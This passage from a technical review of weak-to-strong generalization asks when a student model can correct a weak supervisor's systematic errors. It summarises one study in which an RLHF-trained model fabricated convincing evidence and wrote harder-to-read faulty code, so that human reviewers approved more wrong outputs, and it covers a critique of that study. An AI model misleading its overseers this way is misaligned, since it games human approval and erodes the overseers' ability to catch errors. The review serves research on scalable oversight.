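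The theorem also requires the judge to be wrong less than half the time in each class. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge Java and Python functions that they could check with tests. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, approved 50% of the wrong functions. At that rate the guarantee doesn't cover the class of faulty programs, no matter how many of the mistakes depend on form.

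### Human reviewers and convincing mistakes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence about human supervisors by comparing people's judgements of a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with an automatic reward that imitates their ratings. The study has the same first author as the later work on Internal Coherence Maximization.

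In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a solution to a competition problem, and could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The reward for question answering came from one of two models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. In programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly write a few simple tests.

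Training barely improved correctness, but reviewers approved more of the outputs. The last column counts only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
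| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The reviewers were diligent, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). When its answers were wrong, the trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so reviewers found the logic harder to follow and relied more on their tests.

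In a later ICLR Blogposts paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on part of this result. They examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. The model could therefore learn to sound right, with little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they fixed these problems for the general reward, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

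*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* did not rerun the programming experiment. Training in that experiment cut off about a third of the prompts and limited solutions to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, though the critics would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. In a reply included in the paper, members of the original team defend the set-up as realistic because many companies truncate their training data and people with little time can't check long documents.

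This dispute is about whether ordinary training makes models misleading. The critics did not repeat the human study, and their findings don't change how often the reviewers approved wrong outputs. A student learning from such reviewers would use those approvals as pseudolabels.

We still can't tell from the experiment how many mistakes rewriting could correct, because the outputs before and after training were different answers and programs, not two versions of the same one. The programming results suggest that it depends on how people review. A reviewer who reads the code may notice a bug once a rewrite has split a tangled function into clear parts, but one who only runs tests will probably reach the same verdict, because every safe rewrite produces the same outputs. The trained model's faulty programs could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests, while those from before training typically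 failed the first.

Researchers could measure the share directly by planting bugs in working programs and rewriting each program several ways. They would then take the bugs that reviewers missed in the original and count how many were caught by other reviewers in most of the rewrites. Each reviewer should see a program only once, in a single version, because having seen it before may make the bug easier to find. Wen and colleagues took the same precaution with their questions.

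### Attention and knowledge

A supervisor makes an error of attention when they know enough to judge correctly but overlook the decisive detail. They make an error of knowledge when they lack a fact that decides the case, or believe something false about it. A clearer version of what they are judging may remove an error of attention but not an error of knowledge.

A reviewer can miss the overflow bug in the Java binary search through inattention or ignorance. One who knows that large sums wrap round to negative numbers may still skim past `(lo + hi) / 2` because the formula is so familiar. If a safe rewrite stores `lo + hi` in its own variable before halving it, that reviewer may stop to ask how large the sum can get. A reviewer who has never heard of overflow will approve both versions.

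Attention errors often vary from one occasion to the next. When they do, asking several reviewers is simpler than training a student to correct them. Rewriting the code is more useful when a particular layout hides the bug from nearly everyone.

A comment could supply the missing knowledge. Adding "this sum can exceed the largest integer" is a safe rewrite because it doesn't change what the program does. But only someone who knows about the bug can write it, and a reviewer who doesn't understand overflow can't tell this warning from a false one. Reviewers who trust all such comments will also reject correct programs, as GPT-4o did when comments described the wrong task.

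For subtle bugs, the evidence on whether attention errors or knowledge errors are more common is thin and mixed. The reviewers in the programming experiment had experience with Python and access to the problem description, and they made more errors when the code was harder to read, which suggests that attention was at least part of the problem. The models that Shahriar and colleagues tested seem to have lacked something other than attention. An alarming prompt should have helped them find a flaw they had merely overlooked, but they often warned of a flaw without locating it. Attention errors are probably more common for an off-by-one error in a short function, and knowledge errors for bugs that depend on how a language stores numbers or manages memory.

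In the question-answering task, a further obstacle is that reviewers don't have time to read the whole passage. It is 5,000 tokens long, or roughly 3,700 words, and at 250 words a minute a reviewer can read about a fifth of it in three minutes. The necessary knowledge was in the passage, since the reference answers come from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Rewording the model's argument wouldn't give reviewers the parts they hadn't read, but more time or a quotation of the relevant lines might help.

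### Misconceptions and guesses

A misconception is by definition an error of knowledge, so a rater who holds one will probably make the same mistake however the claim is worded. Paraphrases therefore leave c close to zero for these claims.

When a rater has no firm belief, context matters much more. Shahriar and colleagues recount a classic experiment in which people estimated what percentage of United Nations members are African countries. Those who had just seen the random number 65 estimated 45%, and those who had seen 10 estimated 25%. The first group's estimate implies that the false claim "more than a third of UN members are African" is true, while the second group's implies that it is false. The mistake depends on the presentation, but only because the number shifts the guess, and it would shift guesses about true claims in the same way.

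Psychologists have long known that people tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before or if it is easy to read, whether or not it is true. Canavan and colleagues found that a professor's endorsement changed models' judgements of mathematics solutions. Like GPT-4o's response to comments, these effects change how willing a supervisor is to accept claims, but they don't give the student mostly correct labels for the claims the supervisor gets wrong.

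A model's misconceptions may depend more on wording than a person's do. In the paraphrase experiments described earlier, GPT-4.1 received conflicting grades on 21% of questions about common misconceptions. Although such inconsistency is a fault in a student, it could make some of a supervisor's mistakes correctable, provided that most wordings produce the right answer.

We can also use conflicting verdicts to detect that a supervisor has made a mistake, even when we don't know which verdict is right. If the supervisor accepts one version of a claim and rejects another that means exactly the same, one of the verdicts must be wrong.

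## Can a student correct its supervisor without such neighbourhoods?

A student can improve on its supervisor even when no mislabelled example has a useful neighbour, as long as something else keeps it from learning all of the supervisor's mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an exact formula for a simple case. The labels are numbers, and the student is a linear model that learns whatever part of the labels its features can express and drops the rest. The supervisor's error then has a part the student can express, e₁, and a part it can't, e₂:

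supervisor's squared error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student's squared error = ‖e₁‖² + A,

where A is the squared error that would remain if the student learned from true labels. The student is more accurate than the supervisor if ‖e₂‖² is greater than A.

Systematic errors are hard for the student to correct because it learns every supervisor error that its features can express, and a large pretrained model's features can express many of them. If the model can recognize an off-by-one error, it can probably also learn that the reviewer lets such errors pass.

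Without any true labels, it can even be impossible to know whether the student has improved on its supervisor. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v, but the student's features cover only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. If the true value is u/2 + v, the supervisor's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. If the true value is −u/2 − v, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25. The student is worse than its supervisor in the first case and better in the second, even though the inputs and the supervisor's labels are the same in both.

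### Stronger regularization or fewer labels

Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that in ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, a student with a suitable penalty can make up for a supervisor whose own penalty was too weak. For example, suppose the right weight for a feature is 1, and the supervisor's estimate of it has a random error with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error is then 1. If the student halves the estimate, the variance falls to 0.25 and the squared bias rises from 0 to 0.25, so the expected squared error falls to 0.5.

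This works because the supervisor's error is random. It would not correct a reviewer who gives off-by-one errors a weight of 0 when it should be 1, because halving the weight leaves it at 0.

Moniri and Hassani also show that a student can outperform its supervisor when its penalty suits the task better than the supervisor's does. Such a student could in principle correct a systematic error. For instance, if long variable names make the reviewer too lenient, a heavy penalty on using names would keep the student from learning that leniency. But this only works if somebody knows that names are the problem, or if pretraining has already made names less prominent in the student.

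*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines whether the student needs any such advantage. In its first model, the supervisor and the student are the same kind of linear model, trained without a penalty until they fit their labels as closely as possible. The student can still outperform the supervisor, because a limited number of the supervisor's labels prevents it from reproducing the supervisor exactly. It learns too little of the truth if it has too few of these labels, and also learns the supervisor's noise if it has too many. The numbers of labels that help can form one range or two separate ranges, depending on the amount of noise and how unevenly the inputs vary. The paper also cites a study of language models in which adding more of the supervisor's labels eventually drove the gain towards zero.

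So a student can correct its supervisor without a difference between the two training stages, at least in linear regression. However, this supervisor makes mistakes only because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels, and enough true labels would remove those mistakes. A reviewer who never notices off-by-one errors makes mistakes for a different reason. If that reviewer labels fewer programs, the student has less evidence about everything and no particular reason to get off-by-one errors right.

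### Examples with an easy cue and a hard cue

A program may have an off-by-one error and also crash as soon as it runs. The reviewer rejects it because of the crash. A student that notices both faults may learn that off-by-one errors are a reason to reject a program, and then reject programs whose only fault is an off-by-one error.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes this as a general explanation. It assumes that each input has an easy cue, a hard cue or both, and that the supervisor can use only the easy one. The student should then learn the hard cue better when more inputs have both cues.

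Although it sounds like an alternative to neighbourhoods, their theorem assumes that the correctly labelled examples with both cues expand to the mislabelled ones with only the hard cue. For the latter, it gives

student's error ≤ d + ε − 2cε(1 − d′ − n′),

where d is the student's disagreement with the supervisor on hard-only examples, ε is the supervisor's error on them, and c is the expansion. The student's disagreement and non-robustness on the correctly labelled examples with both cues are d′ and n′. A perfectly accurate and robust student has d = ε and d′ = n′ = 0, so if c is 1 the bound is zero. If c is 0, it guarantees no improvement. Shin and colleagues have therefore identified where useful neighbours might come from, and haven't removed the need for them.

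It also matters here whether the reviewer's errors are random or systematic. Suppose 100 programs have an off-by-one error, and the reviewer rejects the 30 that also crash. If it flips a coin for the other 70, it rejects about 65 of the 100. A student that judges these programs only by the off-by-one error then fits the verdicts best by rejecting all 100, which is correct. But if the reviewer approves all 70, the same student fits the verdicts best by approving all 100. A student that can use both cues can match these verdicts exactly by rejecting only the programs that crash.

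In the simulations by Shin and colleagues, the supervisor does no better than chance on hard-only examples, as in the coin-flip case. They also had a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 19 real language datasets. They estimated which examples had both cues and varied their share of the training set from 0 to 100%. The student generally improved as the share rose, but by varying amounts. Some students stayed below the supervisor, some roughly matched it, and others came close to a model trained on true labels.

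Their method for finding these examples starts by treating any example the supervisor is unsure about as hard-only. That would miss misconceptions the supervisor holds confidently. For example, a rater who is certain that people use only a tenth of their brains gives no sign that the claim is a hard case.

### Stopping early

If a student can copy its supervisor perfectly, the outcome may depend on when training ends. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple neural network that learns from a linear one. The data again contain easy and hard cues, just as a photograph of a dog may show its face, its tail or both.

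With many pseudolabels, the student first learns the cues and reaches almost zero error on new examples, while still disagreeing with many of the supervisor's labels. In the experiments, if training continues until the student fits every pseudolabel, its error rises again to close to the supervisor's. With few pseudolabels, the student memorizes irrelevant details of individual examples, which can be harmless or harmful depending on the amount of data.

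Early stopping can therefore preserve a correction that further training would undo. But Oh and colleagues' result requires enough examples with both cues, and they prove that their supervisor is wrong on exactly half of the hard-only examples, so its correct labels there offset its wrong ones. If the reviewer instead approved every program whose only fault was an off-by-one error, all of those labels would push the student in the wrong direction from the start.

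Early stopping also requires a way to choose when to stop. Accuracy on the reviewer's labels is a poor guide, because it keeps rising while the student learns the reviewer's mistakes.

### What pretraining contributes

Perhaps the student already has the right concept, and the supervisor only has to indicate which concept to use. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using hundreds of saved versions of Pythia and OLMo language models from different stages of pretraining. Early versions did not outperform their supervisors, and the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. Performance also correlated with how clearly a model represented concepts as directions in its activations.

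Their theory treats the student and supervisor as directions in space and measures the student's distance r from the correct direction. Once pretraining has brought the student close enough, the supervisor's labels pull it towards the truth with a strength of at least

μr² − φr,

where μ describes how strongly true labels would pull and φ is a limit on the supervisor's bias. This is positive only while r is greater than φ/μ. Below that distance, the theory no longer guarantees that training helps. A smaller bias lets the student get closer, but more labels with the same bias do not.

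Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find a similar limit in a model where training draws out features the student learned in pretraining. The accuracy their theorem guarantees depends partly on the supervisor's error. They also assume that the supervisor's features already point almost in the right direction, which would not be true of a reviewer who ignores the decisive detail.

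Of these explanations, pretraining seems the most promising for systematic errors because it gives the student a source of information other than the supervisor. A student that already distinguishes faulty loops from correct ones might need only a few examples of obvious bugs to identify the task. The danger is that the student also represents what a typical reviewer would say, and that concept fits the pseudolabels better.

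### Experiments with spurious correlations

Photographs of cows usually show pasture and photographs of camels usually show desert, so a model can learn to identify the animal by its background. This spurious correlation produces systematic errors on photographs where the background is unusual for the animal.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied such errors in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, using four image datasets. Three have misleading backgrounds, and the fourth has a misleading link between age and gender in photos of faces. They paired five pretrained vision models as supervisors and students, kept the models' features fixed and trained only a final classifier. They varied the share of minority images in both the data with true labels that trained the supervisor and the data that the supervisor labelled for the student.

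In the original training sets, minority images make up at most 5%. When the supervisor and the student both learned from data this imbalanced, the student outperformed the supervisor on average on all four datasets. So correction, or at least improvement, is possible when the supervisor is biased. But the gain shrank as the student's data became more balanced, although balanced data usually help a model ignore the background. This may be because the supervisor tends to mislabel the added images. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, more balance in the student's data increased the gain.

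Their theory, for regression, explains why a mismatch matters. In the case where the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, and the student has plenty of pseudolabels, the errors are proportional to

supervisor: p + (t − ℓ)²M

student: 1 + (u − ℓ)²M.

The minority group makes up a share ℓ of the supervisor's data, u of the student's data and t of the test data. M measures how clearly the supervisor's features separate the two groups, and p, which is at least 2, measures how many features the supervisor uses to distinguish them. If u equals ℓ, the student's second term disappears. If ℓ is 40%, u is 10% and t is 50%, the student does worse than the supervisor whenever M is greater than 12.5(p − 1), even with unlimited pseudolabels.

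In this theory, too, both errors shrink to zero if the supervisor has enough true labels, so the theory doesn't describe a permanent blind spot. The image experiments are better evidence, though we can't tell from the average gain how many of the supervisor's background mistakes the student corrected.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues also propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a training penalty that tolerates some wrong pseudolabels. This raised average accuracy over ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on the face dataset to 11.7% on one background dataset. When the supervisor is biased and the student's data is balanced, part of the benefit comes from discarding minority images. Removing examples that the supervisor mislabels can make training safer, but the student then has to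 judge such examples without having learned from them.

### Learning when to trust the supervisor

*Trust Functions* makes this selection with a small neural network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is right. The network learns from a dataset with true labels, then selects pseudolabels on other datasets. For world knowledge, the network learned from the MMLU exam questions and selected answers on five other multiple-choice sets, mostly about school science. About 98% of the selected answers were correct.

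The table shows average accuracy on the five sets. Qwen3-0.6B supervises the Qwen students and OLMo2-1B supervises the OLMo students. "Random" means a random selection of pseudolabels.

| Student | Supervisor | Student before training | Random | Trusted | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
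| OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

The results with trusted labels are almost as good as those with true labels. However, Qwen3-14B is 27 points more accurate than its supervisor before it sees any pseudolabels, so its lead is not evidence that it corrected the supervisor. In the first row, the student and the supervisor start as the same model, and training that model on its own answers still adds 6.6 points. Some of this gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, which requires no new knowledge of science.

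The method worked in mathematics too. A supervisor that solved only 4.3% of AIME competition problems helped a 4-billion-parameter student improve from 10.9% to 22.0%. The student reached 19.6% with randomly selected labels and 22.9% with true ones.

A trust function can detect systematic errors only if the supervisor's activations differ when the supervisor is wrong. They may well differ when it is guessing, but may not when it firmly believes something false. The trust function also needs true labels for similar questions, and it became less reliable when the researchers transferred it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A human supervisor has no activations to read, so the trust function would have to rely on other signs, such as hesitation.

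Even a perfect trust function only removes wrong labels. If it discarded every label where the reviewer missed an off-by-one error, the student would have no labels for programs of that kind. The student could still judge those programs correctly through coverage expansion or prior knowledge, but the filter would provide no evidence that they are faulty.

### Asking the student to refine the labels

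Another approach is to show the student some of the supervisor's labelled examples in a prompt and ask it to write better labels. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, compare this with ordinary training on the supervisor's original labels.

They assume that a language model has learned many hidden concepts, each of which gives its own answers, and that doing a task means using the right mixture of them. The student infers the concepts from the supervisor's examples. If those examples lead it to the right concept only 90% of the time, 10% of the refined labels come from another concept, whose answers may be wrong.

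Under these assumptions, neither method reliably converges on the truth, however many labels the student gets. Ordinary training absorbs the bias in the labels, and refinement retains some uncertainty about which concept the labels express. Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealized procedure that does converge, by working out how the supervisor's labels arise from the hidden concepts, but they consider it impractical for real tasks. With ordinary training or refinement, a student could still beat its supervisor, but it could not reliably close the whole gap.

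The assumptions fit the code reviewer fairly well. If the student has one concept for correct programs and another for programs that look correct to a reviewer, adding more of the reviewer's verdicts to the prompt could lead the student to use the second concept and make the refined labels worse.

In an experiment with GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from ordinary training on weaker models' solutions. Refinement was promising but worked less well than training on a capable model's solutions.

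### Gains on code and factual claims

Burns and colleagues found that gains vary a lot between tasks, so good results on images or film reviews are weak evidence about code and factual claims.

The world-knowledge results in *Trust Functions* are the closest evidence for factual claims. With random pseudolabels, the four students in the table improved on their starting accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 points. But choosing an answer from a short list is easier than judging a free-standing claim, and the averages don't separate common misconceptions from facts the small supervisor didn't know. Wen and colleagues' TruthfulQA result does concern misconceptions, but it involved no supervisor to correct.

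In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) come closer to judging truth step by step. They trained a model to recognize correct steps in reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. The pseudolabels came from language-model judges and from a test of whether other models could reach the right answer from a step. To find reliable labels, they measured how much these sources agreed about a step and about its 20 nearest neighbours in a representation. They required the neighbours to involve similar genes, because steps with similar wording can be biologically unrelated.

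They report competitive performance with fewer labelled steps, but the judges and the tests used the true final answers, so the supervision was not purely weak. They also measure a neighbourhood's reliability by the average agreement among the sources, and sources that share a misconception agree about it. A step surrounded by confidently mislabelled neighbours would therefore count as reliable.

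None of these experiments trains a student to judge whether programs are correct. In Launer and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, the model wrote programs instead of judging them, and showed no clear gain on new tasks.

### How to tell what caused a gain

Suppose a reviewer mislabels 200 of 1,000 programs. Of these mistakes, 120 are random, and the other 80 occur because the reviewer always approves programs with off-by-one errors. A student that avoids all the random mistakes but copies all 80 approvals cuts the error rate from 20% to 8%. If a student trained on true labels would make no mistakes, this one has recovered 60% of the gap between the reviewer and that student without correcting any of the systematic mistakes. An experiment on code should therefore count corrections separately for each kind of bug.

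It also needs to compare the student after training with the student before training. If the student could already recognize a bug and still does after training, it has avoided copying the supervisor's mistake. That is useful, but the supervisor's labels on neighbouring programs may not have contributed to it.

Researchers could test for expansion directly by training the student separately on two sets that contain the same mislabelled programs. In the first set, each mislabelled program would come with several correctly labelled neighbours that share its true label. In the second, those neighbours would be replaced with unrelated programs of similar difficulty whose labels are equally accurate. If the student corrects more mistakes with the first set, the links between neighbouring programs probably matter. If it does equally well with both, something else is responsible.

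Matching the difficulty matters because the choice of examples alone can produce a gain. In the chess experiments of *Trust Functions*, Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on trusted labels and 39.9% after training on true labels for other puzzles. It solved 43.6% after training on the trusted puzzles with the official solutions in place of the supervisor's moves. Most of the advantage therefore came from which puzzles the trust function selected.

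Changing the length of training would not settle the question in the same way, because either early stopping or neighbourhoods could explain a gain that disappears with longer training. Neighbourhoods could explain it because a student that trains for too long may stop treating neighbours alike.
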